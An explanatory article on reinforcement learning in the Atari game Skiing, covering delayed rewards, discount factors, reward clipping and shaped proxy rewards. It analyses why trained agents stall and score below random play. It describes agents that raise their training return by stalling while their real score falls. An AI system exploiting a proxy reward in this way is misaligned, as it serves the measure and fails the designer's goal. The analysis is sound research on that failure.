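# Progress and speed rewards for delayed credit in Atari games, and the risks of proxy rewards

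## How agents learn Atari games, and how Skiing is scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, are among the most common test beds because their scores can serve as rewards. In many of these games, points follow soon after the action that earned them, but in a few, the agent finds out how well it did only when the game ends. The clearest case is *Skiing*, a slalom game that Activision published in 1980, which penalizes the skier for missed gates at the finish line. Designers can add earlier rewards, for example for getting closer to the next gate or for moving fast, but the agent may then learn to collect these rewards and neglect the race.

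### States, actions, rewards and returns

At each step the agent observes the state of the game and chooses an action. The game then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which can be positive, negative or zero. In Skiing the state includes the skier's position, direction and speed, and the gates and trees ahead. An episode is one full game.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Some policies are simple enough to read. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a Skiing agent whose policy is a decision tree. In one state shown in the paper, the agent steers right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the gate's left flag is more than 15 pixels. Most policies for Atari games are neural networks, which nobody can read in this way.

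Training searches for a policy with a high return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step that the reward lies in the future:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose an agent receives −5 on each of three steps and −500 on the fourth. The undiscounted sum is −515. With γ = 0.9, the four rewards count as −5, −4.5, −4.05 and −364.5, so the discounted return is −378.05. Three steps of discounting reduce the large penalty by more than a quarter.

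In practice, γ is much closer to 1. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021) describes 1/(1−γ) as the effective time horizon, roughly the number of steps beyond which an agent can ignore rewards. This horizon is 100 steps for γ = 0.99, the setting Delfosse and colleagues used, and 5,000 steps for γ = 0.9998, about the largest value that Wang and Ueda report for their own algorithm.

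An agent in the middle of an episode does not know its return yet, so it works with an estimate. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. The value of an action in a state, usually written Q, is the return it can expect after taking that action. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, corrects these estimates after every step:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

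Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In an example with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the old estimate is −10, the reward is −5 and the best estimate in the next state is −20. The experience gives a value of −5 + 0.9 × (−20) = −23, and the estimate moves halfway there, to −16.5. Because each update uses the next state's estimate, the effect of a reward spreads backwards through the episode one state at a time.

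Two algorithms are common in Atari research. The deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate Q. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a policy network directly and uses a second network's value estimates to assess whether an action was better or worse than expected.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Nearly all of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a platform that lets learning agents play dozens of Atari 2600 games. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) give several reasons for its popularity, including that an independent party developed the games, which keeps them free of the experimenter's bias. A designer who adds rewards for one particular game loses some of that advantage.

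An agent's usual input is the screen, a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, though researchers can choose a greyscale version or the console's 128 bytes of memory. A single image does not show which way things are moving, so many agents receive the last few images together. Others work from a list of objects. *OCAtari* (2023), a framework for object-centred learning on these games, supplies such lists, and Delfosse and colleagues used it to give their agents each object's class, position, previous position, size and orientation. With this list, a designer can write a reward for approaching a gate in a line or two of code, because subtracting coordinates gives the distance to a flag, whereas with raw pixels the designer would first have to locate the flag in the image.

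The console draws a new image, or frame, sixty times a second. Each action an agent chooses lasts for several frames, which is called frame skipping. In the current version of the environment, v5, each action lasts for four frames, according to the platform's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments*. An agent therefore makes about 15 decisions per second of play, or 600 in a 40-second run. Some older versions pick the number of frames at random from two, three and four.

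The original games contain no randomness, so the same actions always produce the same game. An agent could therefore reach a high score by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions, where the environment sometimes ignores the agent's new choice and repeats its previous action. The probability of this is 25% in v5 and zero in v4. Because sticky actions can lower an agent's results, the Farama Foundation warns researchers to check these settings before comparing training curves. The same check is needed when comparing scores from different papers.

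Researchers judge an agent by its game score, the undiscounted sum of the game's rewards over an episode. Agents nevertheless train on discounted returns, and Machado and colleagues note that they generally score better that way. Many agents also train on clipped rewards, which keep only the sign of each reward (−1, 0 or 1). Clipping allows the same parameters to be used for games with very different point scales, but it also gives the agent the same reward of −1 for a penalty of 5 as for a penalty of 5,000.

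### The rules of Skiing

The player controls a skier who can move down the slope but not back up. The skier stays near the top of the screen while the hill scrolls past, and the agent can turn right, turn left or do nothing. The aim is to pass through every gate as quickly as possible. A gate is the space between two poles at the same height on the slope. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) specifies that the skier has to go between both poles of the same gate. Hitting a pole or a tree makes the skier jump back briefly before carrying on.

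Turning slows a run down. Arcade History's *Skiing* entry reprints advice from the game's designer, Bob Whitehead, who told players to keep their skis pointed as straight down the hill as possible, because the less they cross the slope, the sooner they reach the bottom. A good run stays as straight as it can while still turning enough to pass through the gates.

Skiing penalizes the agent for time and for missed gates. Every step brings a small negative reward until the skier reaches the finish, and each missed gate adds five seconds. The thesis *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022) describes the game as adding the gate penalties to the elapsed time when the skier reaches the bottom. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) also notes that these penalties arrive in aggregate. A gate missed near the top therefore doesn't affect the reward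 for hundreds of decisions, and the final total doesn't show which gates the skier missed.

Skiing scores fit the rule on the Farama Foundation's *Skiing* page, which counts penalties as additional seconds. Delfosse and colleagues instead describe the final sum as a large reward proportional to the gates passed. Rewarding gates passed would rank runs of the same duration in the same order as penalizing gates missed. But a reward worth five seconds per gate would give good runs a positive total, and even the human reference score is well below zero.

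### What a Skiing score means

Published Skiing scores are large negative numbers, and converting them back into seconds and gates takes some care. The Farama Foundation page lists seconds as the only rewards, but it doesn't give the unit the environment reports them in or the number of gates.

The unit is almost certainly a hundredth of a second. The game's clock reads in hundredths, as in the slalom time of 28.21 seconds on the *Skiing* page of TASVideos, a site that collects tool-assisted game runs. The step rewards also fit this unit. Delfosse and colleagues report that they vary between −3 and −7 and call them seconds, but a single decision does not last several seconds. One frame lasts 1/60 of a second, or about 1.7 hundredths, so a decision that covers two to four frames takes between 3.3 and 6.7 hundredths, which rounds to the reported range. Their appendix gives a skip of five frames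 for v5, but a step would then take about 8 hundredths, which is outside that range, so the documented four fits better. If the unit were whole seconds, the reference score for random play would represent a ski run of nearly five hours.

The Skiing cartridge holds five slalom courses, and Arcade History lists the first, the novice run, with 20 gates. The environment offers only one mode of Skiing, which appears to be this course. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tracks a counter in the game's memory that starts at 32, which is written 20 in hexadecimal, and games of this period often stored the digits they displayed in that form. This identification is an inference from the code and the course list, not a statement by the environment's maintainers.

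With both facts in place, the score follows from a short formula:

game score = −(100 × seconds on the slope + 500 × gates missed)

A skier who takes 40 seconds and misses three gates scores −(4,000 + 1,500) = −5,500. Missing all 20 gates subtracts 10,000 points, as much as 100 seconds of skiing.

An agent that picks its actions at random scores −17,098, and a reference human scores −4,336. Delfosse and colleagues list both figures, citing an earlier paper by van Hasselt and colleagues. The human total is 43.36 seconds, including penalties. A clean run of that length would get the same score as a run of 33.36 seconds with two missed gates. The random total is 170.98 seconds. Penalties can account for at most 100 of those, so random play is slow as well as inaccurate, spending at least 70.98 seconds on the slope on average.

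Scores in different games have nothing in common, and researchers put them on one scale with the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0% and the reference human scores 100%. An agent that beats the human scores above 100%, and one that does worse than random play scores below 0%. In Skiing, the two reference scores are 12,762 points apart, so each missed gate lowers the score by about 4 percentage points and each second lowers it by a little under 1. The runs below are invented to show how time and missed gates trade off.

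| Seconds on the slope | Gates missed | Game score | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | −4,000 | 103% |
| 40 | 3 | −5,500 | 91% |
| 90 | 0 | −9,000 | 63% |
| 30 | 20 | −13,000 | 32% |

A slow, careful run scores far better than a fast one that ignores every gate. Even the fast run comfortably beats random play, which not all trained agents do.

### The reward in training and the score in judging

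Reward shaping adds per-step rewards, written by the designer, to those the game already gives. The added rewards are meant to give the agent earlier feedback than the game does on whether it is doing well.

A designer can go further and replace the game's reward altogether. *HackAtari* (2024), a toolkit for modifying Atari games, uses Skiing as its example and shows a reward function that rewards the agent for each gate passed and gives zero on every other step. This reward doesn't include time, so an agent trained on it has no direct reason to hurry.

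In both cases, the agent trains on a different reward from the score used to evaluate it. Researchers have to keep the two apart, or an agent could appear to improve only because its training reward had been made larger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* followed the usual practice. It trained its agents on a modified Skiing reward with terms for the skier's orientation and speed and a bonus of 100,000 whenever the gate counter changed. An agent could collect millions of points under this reward and still finish with a poor time. For the final evaluation, the paper used the game's original reward so that its results stayed comparable with other researchers'.

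The game score is itself an imperfect measure of what people want from a player. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what a human would consider the main goal. In Skiing, the score closely matches what a human racer would want, because it is the finishing time plus penalties, and the racer would try to keep both low.

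## Delayed rewards, sparse rewards and credit assignment

Because Skiing gives a single penalty for all missed gates at the finish, an agent has to work out which of its hundreds of actions led to that penalty. This is the credit assignment problem. Researchers also describe Skiing as having sparse rewards, which is a different problem.

### Four terms

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines credit assignment as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. Chess is a common example. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that a program that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw can't attribute a win to its last move alone, because the whole sequence of moves contributed.

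An action can be optimal and still deserve no credit. Pignatelli and colleagues give an example in which the first action determines the outcome. Later actions cannot change it, so they are all optimal, but none deserves credit for it.

A delayed reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. Sometimes an action leads to reward only if others follow, as when an agent picks up a key and then has to find the door. In other cases the action determines the outcome immediately, but the agent observes the result much later. Missing a gate in Skiing is an example, since the skier can't go back up the slope to correct it.

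A sparse reward is zero on almost every step. Pignatelli and colleagues note that researchers often confuse sparse rewards with delayed ones. An agent's actions may often change the outcome when rewards are delayed, but it learns their effect late. When rewards are sparse, few actions affect the outcome, so the agent has little to learn from on most steps.

A game poses a hard exploration problem when an agent is unlikely to find any reward by trial and error. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot et al., 2020) describes games where a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first positive reward. The agent has to reach that reward through exploration before it can assign credit to the actions that led to it.

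In practice it is hard to tell which of the two has failed. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) separates them with a test called the Combinatorial Lock, in which the agent moves along a chain of 5 to 25 steps. At each step it can continue or take a shortcut. Continuing earns nothing until a reward of 1 at the end, while a shortcut ends the episode with a smaller reward. Measured from the start, reaching the end is worth about twice as much as any shortcut. Every agent starts with one recorded success, so an agent that still doesn't learn has a credit assignment problem.

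### Four games compared

In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth. The agent gets +1 when its opponent misses, −1 when it misses, and zero the rest of the time. This reward is sparse, but the delay is short, because the ball crosses the screen only once between the decisive stroke and the point. Exploration is easy too, since even a random player receives a nonzero reward at the end of every rally.

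Bowling has a longer delay. A game lasts ten turns, with up to two throws in each. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) explains that a player who knocks down all the pins in one turn gets the points for them at the end of the next turn, along with that turn's points. An agent could therefore credit the wrong throw. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) puts the time between the first relevant action and the reward at 200 frames, or 50 decisions at four frames each.

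Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character climbs and jumps through underground rooms, is hard for another reason. The points for the first key arrive as soon as the character touches it, but the key is hard to reach because the route is long and most mistakes are fatal.

| Game | When rewards arrive | Delay after the deciding action | Does random play find rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | At the end of each rally | One crossing of the screen | Yes |
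| Bowling | After a turn, or one turn later if all the pins fall at once | About 200 frames | Yes |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Rarely | Short | Almost never |
| Skiing | Every step for time, at the finish for gates | Up to the whole run for gates | Yes |

Papers disagree about the reward in Skiing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* calls it "malformed and sparse". Badia and colleagues write that the game gives its reward only at the end, and *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) also uses Skiing as an example of a game with a single final reward. But Wang and Ueda describe a small penalty on every step, which is consistent with the step rewards of −3 to −7 reported by Delfosse and colleagues. On that evidence, Skiing's reward isn't strictly sparse, because it is almost never zero.

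The step penalties are frequent, but the agent can't learn to steer through gates from them because it loses about 5 points whether it turns towards a gate or away from it. Only the reward at the finish depends on the gates. An agent can therefore learn early in training that taking longer lowers its score, before it has learned anything about gates.

To study delay on its own, *Read and Reap the Rewards* modified versions of tennis, Breakout and Pac-Man so that the agent received its whole score at the end of the game. The paper states that this doesn't change the optimisation problem, which is true if the agent maximises the undiscounted total. But an agent that discounts later rewards values the same points less when they arrive at the end.

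### The effective horizon

Discounting multiplies a reward d steps away by γ^d. *KPHarness* (2026), a paper on agents that play long games, uses this formula for a bonus at the end of a task. The table applies the formula to Skiing, using Wang and Ueda's episode lengths of about 500 steps for a near-optimal run and 1,300 for random play.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 500 steps | Weight at 1,300 steps |
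|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.0002% |
| 0.998 | 500 | 82% | 37% | 7% |
| 0.9998 | 5,000 | 98% | 90% | 77% |

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is also the discounted return from a reward of 1 on every step forever. It isn't a sharp cut-off, since a reward that many steps away still has about 37% of its weight. A reward five times as far away has less than 1%.

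With γ = 0.99, the 500-point penalty for missing a gate counts for only 3.3 points, or roughly one step's time penalty, when the finish is 500 steps away. Wang and Ueda conclude that γ must be at least about 0.998 for the agent to connect early misses with the final penalty. They chose a much higher value, near 0.9998, partly because a low γ makes stalling worthwhile for the agent.

A higher discount factor makes returns vary more from run to run, because they reach further into the future and so include more chance events and more of the agent's own later choices. Badia and colleagues trained a family of policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999 and used an automatic procedure to select one at the start of each episode. They expected policies with lower factors to make more progress early in training, and those with higher factors later.

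The discount factor limits how much a late penalty can affect the value of earlier actions. How quickly an agent learns about the penalty also depends on how its algorithm carries rewards back to those actions.

### Monte Carlo returns

A Monte Carlo method updates its estimates after the episode ends. For each step, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed and moves its estimate for that state or action towards the sum. The final penalty therefore affects the estimate for the first action after a single episode, with weight γ^d.

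These sums are unbiased because they contain only rewards the agent received, not estimates. Their average over many runs approaches the true value of the policy. However, they have high variance, since the return after one action also includes the effects of everything that happened later.

Suppose that in Skiing, one action always takes the skier through a certain gate and another always makes the skier miss it, while the skier misses each of the other 19 gates half the time, independently. The two actions differ by 500 points, but the other gates make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 1,090 points. Leaving time and discounting aside, the agent needs about 38 runs with each action to bring the standard error of the comparison down to 250 points, half the difference between the actions. If the game penalized each missed gate immediately, one run with each action would be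 enough.

The same noise affects methods that adjust a policy directly. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) calls a late reward a weak, high-variance signal for early decisions. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an action more or less likely in proportion to its estimated advantage, which is how much better it was than the policy's average action in that state. If the estimate comes mainly from the final result, these methods adjust good and bad actions in the same run in the same direction.

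*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes two errors that occur when agents learn long tasks this way. Useless actions in a successful run become more likely, and useful actions in a failed run become less likely. A skier who takes the tenth gate perfectly but misses most of the others may learn to avoid the turn that worked.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the end of the episode. Q-learning is one version of it, and others apply the same kind of update to the value of a state, V. Each update moves the estimate by a fraction α of the prediction error, δ:

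δ = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. It lowers variance, because each update depends on only one reward and one next state. But it introduces bias, because the next state's estimate may be wrong, and usually is early in training.

The table below shows how a 500-point penalty spreads back through the last three states of a run. All estimates start at zero, the learning rate α is 0.5, and γ is 1. The agent visits the states in order and updates each state's estimate as it leaves that state. The example leaves out the time penalties.

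| After run | Three steps before the finish | Two steps before | One step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −250 |
| 2 | 0 | −125 | −375 |
| 3 | −62.5 | −250 | −437.5 |

The correct value for all three states is −500. After three runs, the estimate for the earliest state has moved only an eighth of the way there. In Skiing, the penalty has to propagate back through hundreds of states.

Researchers disagree about how fast the number of updates grows with the delay. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* says that the number of bootstrapping steps is proportional to the length of the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with it. In a simple chain like the one in the table, growth can be linear or exponential, depending on the learning rate α. If α is fixed, the estimate d steps before the finish gets about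 halfway to its correct value after d/α runs. For 500 steps and α = 0.1, that is about 5,000 runs. If the agent gives all its past experience equal weight, α falls to 1/n on the nth run, and the number of runs grows roughly as e^d.

Neither count applies directly to a deep reinforcement learning agent. DQN stores its experience and reuses it many times, and updating a neural network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for similar states. Both can speed up learning considerably.

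Slow learning can also keep the agent from getting the experience it needs. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* argues that in the Combinatorial Lock, a TD agent may settle on a shortcut before the value of the final reward has reached the start of the chain. It then stops visiting the end, so it gets no more experience of the final reward to learn from. Skiing has a similar shortcut, since going straight down saves time on every run, while the penalty for missed gates takes much longer to learn.

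Intermediate rewards shorten the delay that value estimates have to span. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) trained a model to simplify a robot's map of places to explore, and rewarded it mainly for how much of the environment the robot had covered by the end. The researchers added small rewards for the immediate benefit of each simplification. They report that these rewards didn't fully solve the problem but were critical for learning a value function.

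### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO usually calculates its advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which combines the two approaches. It adds up the prediction errors from the current step onwards and gives later ones less weight:

advantage = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the first error remains, so the result is the one-step TD estimate, which has low variance but high bias. At λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the Monte Carlo return minus the value of the current state. Values in between trade bias against variance.

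A common setting is γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, which makes γλ equal to 0.9405. A prediction error 100 steps ahead then has a weight of 0.9405¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The weights add up to about 17, so most of the influence comes from roughly the next second of play. Raising γ to 0.9998 with λ still at 0.95 increases the weight at 100 steps only to about 0.6%. With λ = 1 that weight would be 98%, but the estimate would again have the variance of Monte Carlo returns.

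Until the value network learns to predict the gate penalty, the penalty causes one large prediction error at the finish. Training then attributes most of the penalty to the skier's actions in the last second, though the skier may have missed the gates half a minute earlier. Pignatelli and colleagues describe this as using time as a stand-in for causation. They note that the assumption is especially poor early in training, when an agent may take an important action and then hundreds of irrelevant ones before it receives the reward.

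The problem eases as the value estimates improve. According to Wang and Ueda, the screen displays the number of gates not yet passed. A network that has learned how this number relates to the final score can change its estimate as soon as the skier passes or misses a gate. The prediction error then occurs close to the turn that caused it, where GAE gives it nearly full weight.

Better estimates can't make up for a low discount factor, however. The value network learns to predict the discounted return, so with γ = 0.99, even a perfect prediction includes only 0.7% of a penalty 500 steps away.

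### Reward clipping

All of these methods assume that the agent receives the full penalty, but it doesn't if its rewards are clipped to the range from −1 to 1. In Skiing, missing one gate brings a penalty of 500 at the finish and missing twenty brings 10,000, but clipping turns both into −1.

The ordinary time penalty of 3 to 7 points also becomes −1, so the reward on the final step differs by at most one point between a perfect run and one that misses every gate. The undiscounted return is roughly minus the number of steps. An agent that maximises it should head for the finish as fast as it can and ignore the gates, whatever its discount factor and however well it assigns credit.

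A published score fits this prediction. Wang and Ueda list −12,958 for Rainbow, an extension of DQN, and note that its reward clipping prevents it from learning Skiing. Under the scoring formula, a run of 29.58 seconds that misses all 20 gates gives that score. Other combinations of time and misses could produce the same average, so the score doesn't prove that Rainbow skied straight down.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing rewards by the largest one so far, which preserves their ratios. If the largest penalty is 10,000, one missed gate becomes −0.05 and twenty become −1. But a time penalty of 5 shrinks to −0.0005, which may be hard for a network to distinguish from noise.

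An agent trained on clipped rewards can still ski well if it gets information about the gates from another source. Xiao and colleagues also clipped the game's reward, but added rewards based on a human operator's judgements of individual states and actions. Their agents averaged about −4,400, close to the human reference score.

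## Why trained agents can score below random play

Several trained agents have scored much worse than random play in Skiing. Discounting and reward clipping can keep an agent from learning about the gates, but an agent that has learned nothing might be expected to match random play, not fall below it. Delfosse and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on the game's own rewards, one that worked from a list of objects and a standard PPO agent that worked from the screen image. Both averaged −23,004 points, with a standard deviation of 10,333. Random play averages −17,098, so both have a human-normalised score of about −46%.

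With added rewards for progress and speed, the object-based agent averaged −6,530 in test games. A bad moment in training can't explain this score, because the researchers trained each kind of agent three times for 20 million frames, tested it every 500,000 frames and kept the best version from each run. Those versions then played the 60 test games.

### Published Skiing scores

The table below lists scores published between 2017 and 2024 for agents that had no rewards written specially for Skiing. R2D2 extends DQN with a network that has a memory. NGU (Never Give Up) adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57 builds on NGU and chooses its discount factor automatically. C-DQN is DQN with a modified loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. MuZero learns a model of the game and uses it to plan.

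| Agent | Year | Discount factor | Game score | Human-normalised score | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-DQN | 2021 | about 0.9998 | −3,697 | 105% | Wang and Ueda |
| R2D2, automatic discount | 2020 | chosen during training | −3,851 | 104% | Badia and colleagues |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 0.99 to 0.9999 | −4,203 | 101% | Badia and colleagues |
| R2D2, high discount | 2020 | 0.9999 | −4,596 | 98% | Badia and colleagues |
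| R2D2, long sequences | 2020 | 0.997 | −10,784 | 49% | Badia and colleagues |
| Rainbow | 2018 | – | −12,958 | 32% | Wang and Ueda |
| PPO, earlier result | 2017 | – | −13,901 | 25% | Delfosse and colleagues |
| *Random play* | | | −17,098 | 0% | |
| NGU, separate networks | 2020 | several | −19,818 | −21% | Badia and colleagues |
| PPO, clipped rewards | 2024 | 0.99 | −22,983 | −46% | Delfosse and colleagues |
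| PPO, unclipped rewards | 2024 | 0.99 | −23,004 | −46% | Delfosse and colleagues |
| Object-based, unguided | 2024 | 0.99 | −23,004 | −46% | Delfosse and colleagues |
| DQN | 2021 | about 0.9998 | −29,751 | −99% | Wang and Ueda |
| MuZero | 2019 | – | −29,968 | −101% | Badia and colleagues |

Six of the thirteen agents score below random play. Small differences between rows mean little because the papers used different test settings. For example, Delfosse and colleagues' agents played with sticky actions in the v5 environment, while the agents tested by Wang and Ueda and by Badia and colleagues did not. The gap between −4,000 and −30,000 is far too large to come from such differences in settings.

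MuZero scores below random play in only two of the 57 games that Badia and colleagues list, Skiing and the space game Solaris. They identify both as games where an agent has to assign credit over long sequences of actions.

### The stalling condition

Wang and Ueda suggest that a low discount factor gives the agent a reason to stall. The penalty for missed gates counts for less the later it arrives, so a longer run can have a higher discounted return despite the extra time. Stalling also puts more time between the early decisions and the penalty, so the agent needs an even higher discount factor to connect the two.

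Whether stalling pays depends on the cost of one step, c, and the penalty waiting at the finish, P. An agent that never finishes pays c on every step, so its discounted return is

−c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = −c/(1−γ)

An agent that finishes after n more steps pays c on each of them and then pays P:

−c(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) − γⁿP

Subtracting the second return from the first gives the advantage of never finishing:

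γⁿ × (P − c/(1−γ))

Since γⁿ is always positive, stalling gives a higher return than finishing whenever P is greater than c/(1−γ), however far away the finish is. Each further step of delay then raises the return slightly, so finishing never becomes worthwhile.

In Skiing, a step of four frames lasts a fifteenth of a second, so c is about 6.67 points. Published results support this value. Badia and colleagues give −3,272 as the best possible score, and Wang and Ueda say a near-optimal run takes about 500 steps, which gives about 6.5 points per step.

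The agent loses 500 points for each missed gate, as many as it loses over 75 steps of skiing. Stalling therefore gives a higher discounted return when 75 times the number of missed gates is more than the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

| γ | Effective horizon in steps | Cost of never finishing, c/(1−γ) | Missed gates from which stalling pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 667 | 2 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 2,222 | 5 |
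| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,667 | 14 |
| 0.9998 | 5,000 | 33,333 | Never |

At γ = 0.9998, an agent would have to miss 67 gates before stalling became the better choice, and the course appears to have only 20. With 20 gates, stalling is never the better choice when γ is above about 0.9993.

These conclusions depend little on the exact step penalty. With a penalty of 3 points per step, the smallest that Delfosse and colleagues report, stalling would give a higher discounted return with one or more missed gates at γ = 0.99 and with seven or more at γ = 0.999. With a penalty of 7 points, the thresholds would be two and fifteen missed gates. At γ = 0.9998, stalling would never give a higher return under either penalty.

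Random play in Skiing misses most of the gates, and an agent early in training probably does too. With γ = 0.99 or even 0.999, such an agent would get a higher return by stalling than by finishing. Learning to pass through the gates would raise its return further, because a clean run has no penalty to delay, but until then stalling can be the best policy it has found.

### Evidence from episode lengths

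Wang and Ueda report that a run takes 500 steps with near-optimal play, 1,300 with random play, and about 4,500 when the player slows down a lot. Multiplying each length by 6.67 points per step gives the part of the score that comes from time, and the rest comes from missed gates.

| Type of run | Steps | Time | Points lost to time | Published score | Points left for missed gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
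| Near-optimal | 500 | 33 seconds | 3,333 | −3,272 | None |
| Random play | 1,300 | 87 seconds | 8,667 | −17,098 | 8,431, or about 17 gates |
| Slowed down | 4,500 | 300 seconds | 30,000 | −29,751 (DQN) | None |

The random player's figures fit a run that passes about three gates on a 20-gate course. The slow run is more surprising. Time alone accounts for all of DQN's score and all of MuZero's −29,968. A skier who skied down slowly and missed every gate would lose another 10,000 points at the finish.

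The slow run also lasts almost exactly five minutes, which suggests that a time limit, set by either the game or the experimenters, ended these episodes before the skier reached the bottom. If so, the stalled agents never received the gate penalty. The scores near −30,000 would then come from skiers who had stopped or nearly stopped, regardless of how many gates they had missed.

Discounting can change which of these runs has the highest return. The next table gives the return from the start for a clean run of 500 steps, a run of 1,300 steps that misses 17 gates, and a stalled run that a time limit ends after 4,500 steps, with no gate penalty. The last column is the undiscounted return, which is the game score.

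| Type of run | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9998 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 500 steps | −662.29 | −2,624 | −3,172 | −3,333 |
| 17 gates missed, 1,300 steps | −666.68 | −7,166 | −14,186 | −17,167 |
| Stalled, 4,500 steps | −666.67 | −6,593 | −19,782 | −30,000 |

At γ = 0.99, the stalled run has a higher discounted return than the run that misses 17 gates by only about 0.02 points, even though the stalled run's game score is nearly 13,000 points worse. At γ = 0.999, stalling has an advantage of more than 500 points. The three runs rank in the same order as in the game score only at γ = 0.9998. An agent with a lower discount factor can therefore improve its training return while its game score falls below that of random play.

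At γ = 0.99, even the clean run is only 4.4 points better than stalling, out of a total of about 667, so an agent at the top of the hill has very little reason to choose one kind of run over another. The difference is much larger near the finish. With 17 gates missed and 100 steps to go, finishing gives a discounted return of about −3,534, while stopping gives about −667. An agent that has learned to predict the penalty therefore has the strongest reason to stop just before receiving it. Once it stops there, it gets no more experience of the finish.

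The two R2D2 results give some support to this account. R2D2 averaged −10,784 with a discount factor of 0.997 and −4,596 with 0.9999. The score was better with the higher discount factor, as expected, but that may not be the only cause, because the first version also appears to have trained on longer sequences.

However, the lower score is well above the −30,000 of a stalled run. At γ = 0.997, stalling gives a higher return than finishing if the agent misses five or more gates. If this agent missed four gates or fewer, it must have taken about as long as random play to reach the bottom. If it missed more, it finished even though stalling would have given a higher return. An agent that would benefit from stalling still has to discover that it can.

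### Agents with no reason to stall

DQN's result is harder to explain. Wang and Ueda trained DQN with the same discount factor as C-DQN, about 0.9998, at which stalling is never the better strategy. DQN still averaged −29,751, with a standard error of only 224 across three runs, so all three must have stalled or nearly stalled. The two algorithms differed only in their loss functions, yet C-DQN beat the human reference score.

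The likely cause is unstable training. Wang and Ueda report significant instability or divergence in the loss of every DQN agent they trained on their four difficult games, including Skiing. DQN chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so badly wrong estimates can lead it to stall even though stalling lowers its true return. A high discount factor removes the incentive to stall but doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to finish.

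Delfosse and colleagues' PPO agent with clipped rewards, which averaged −22,983, is another exception. Clipping leaves it no gate penalty worth delaying, so it should head straight for the finish. Rainbow's score and the earlier PPO result of −13,901 both fit that behaviour. A skier who missed all 20 gates and finished in 39 seconds would score about −13,900.

A weak training signal may explain the difference. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 on every step, finishing in 500 steps gives a return of −99.34, while taking 4,500 steps gives −100.00, so finishing quickly gains only 0.66. The advantage grows as the skier nears the bottom, but an agent that stops near the top never gets that far.

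PPO's training method could make this worse. Delfosse and colleagues normalised the advantages, which means rescaling them to the same typical size in every batch of experience. This helps the agent learn from small but real differences between actions, but it also means that the agent makes updates of the usual size when nearly all the variation is noise. Over many updates, its policy could drift towards one action for no good reason. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

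The results offer some evidence that the agents ended up repeating one action. The object-based agent and the PPO agent with unclipped rewards have exactly the same mean score and standard deviation. They received different inputs and used different networks, so their results would be unlikely to match exactly if they had learned to respond to the gates. If both repeated one action throughout each game, their inputs would make no difference.

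Sticky actions wouldn't separate them either, because they change nothing for an agent that always chooses the same action. The agent with clipped rewards played in the v4 environment with a different setup, and its average differs by only 21 points, about a fifth of a second.

The large standard deviation also fits a mixture of two outcomes. If two of the three training runs had the same score and the third had a different one, the published mean and standard deviation would give about −30,300 for the two and −8,400 for the third. A score of −30,300 is within about 1% of the score for a five-minute stall. The −8,400 could come from a fast, nearly straight descent that happened to pass some of the gates, for example one that took 29 seconds and missed 11 gates.

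This reconstruction is an inference, because the paper reports only averages for Skiing and other sets of scores could produce the same figures. The identical entries could also be a copying error in the paper's table, although that wouldn't explain why the third agent's mean differs only slightly.

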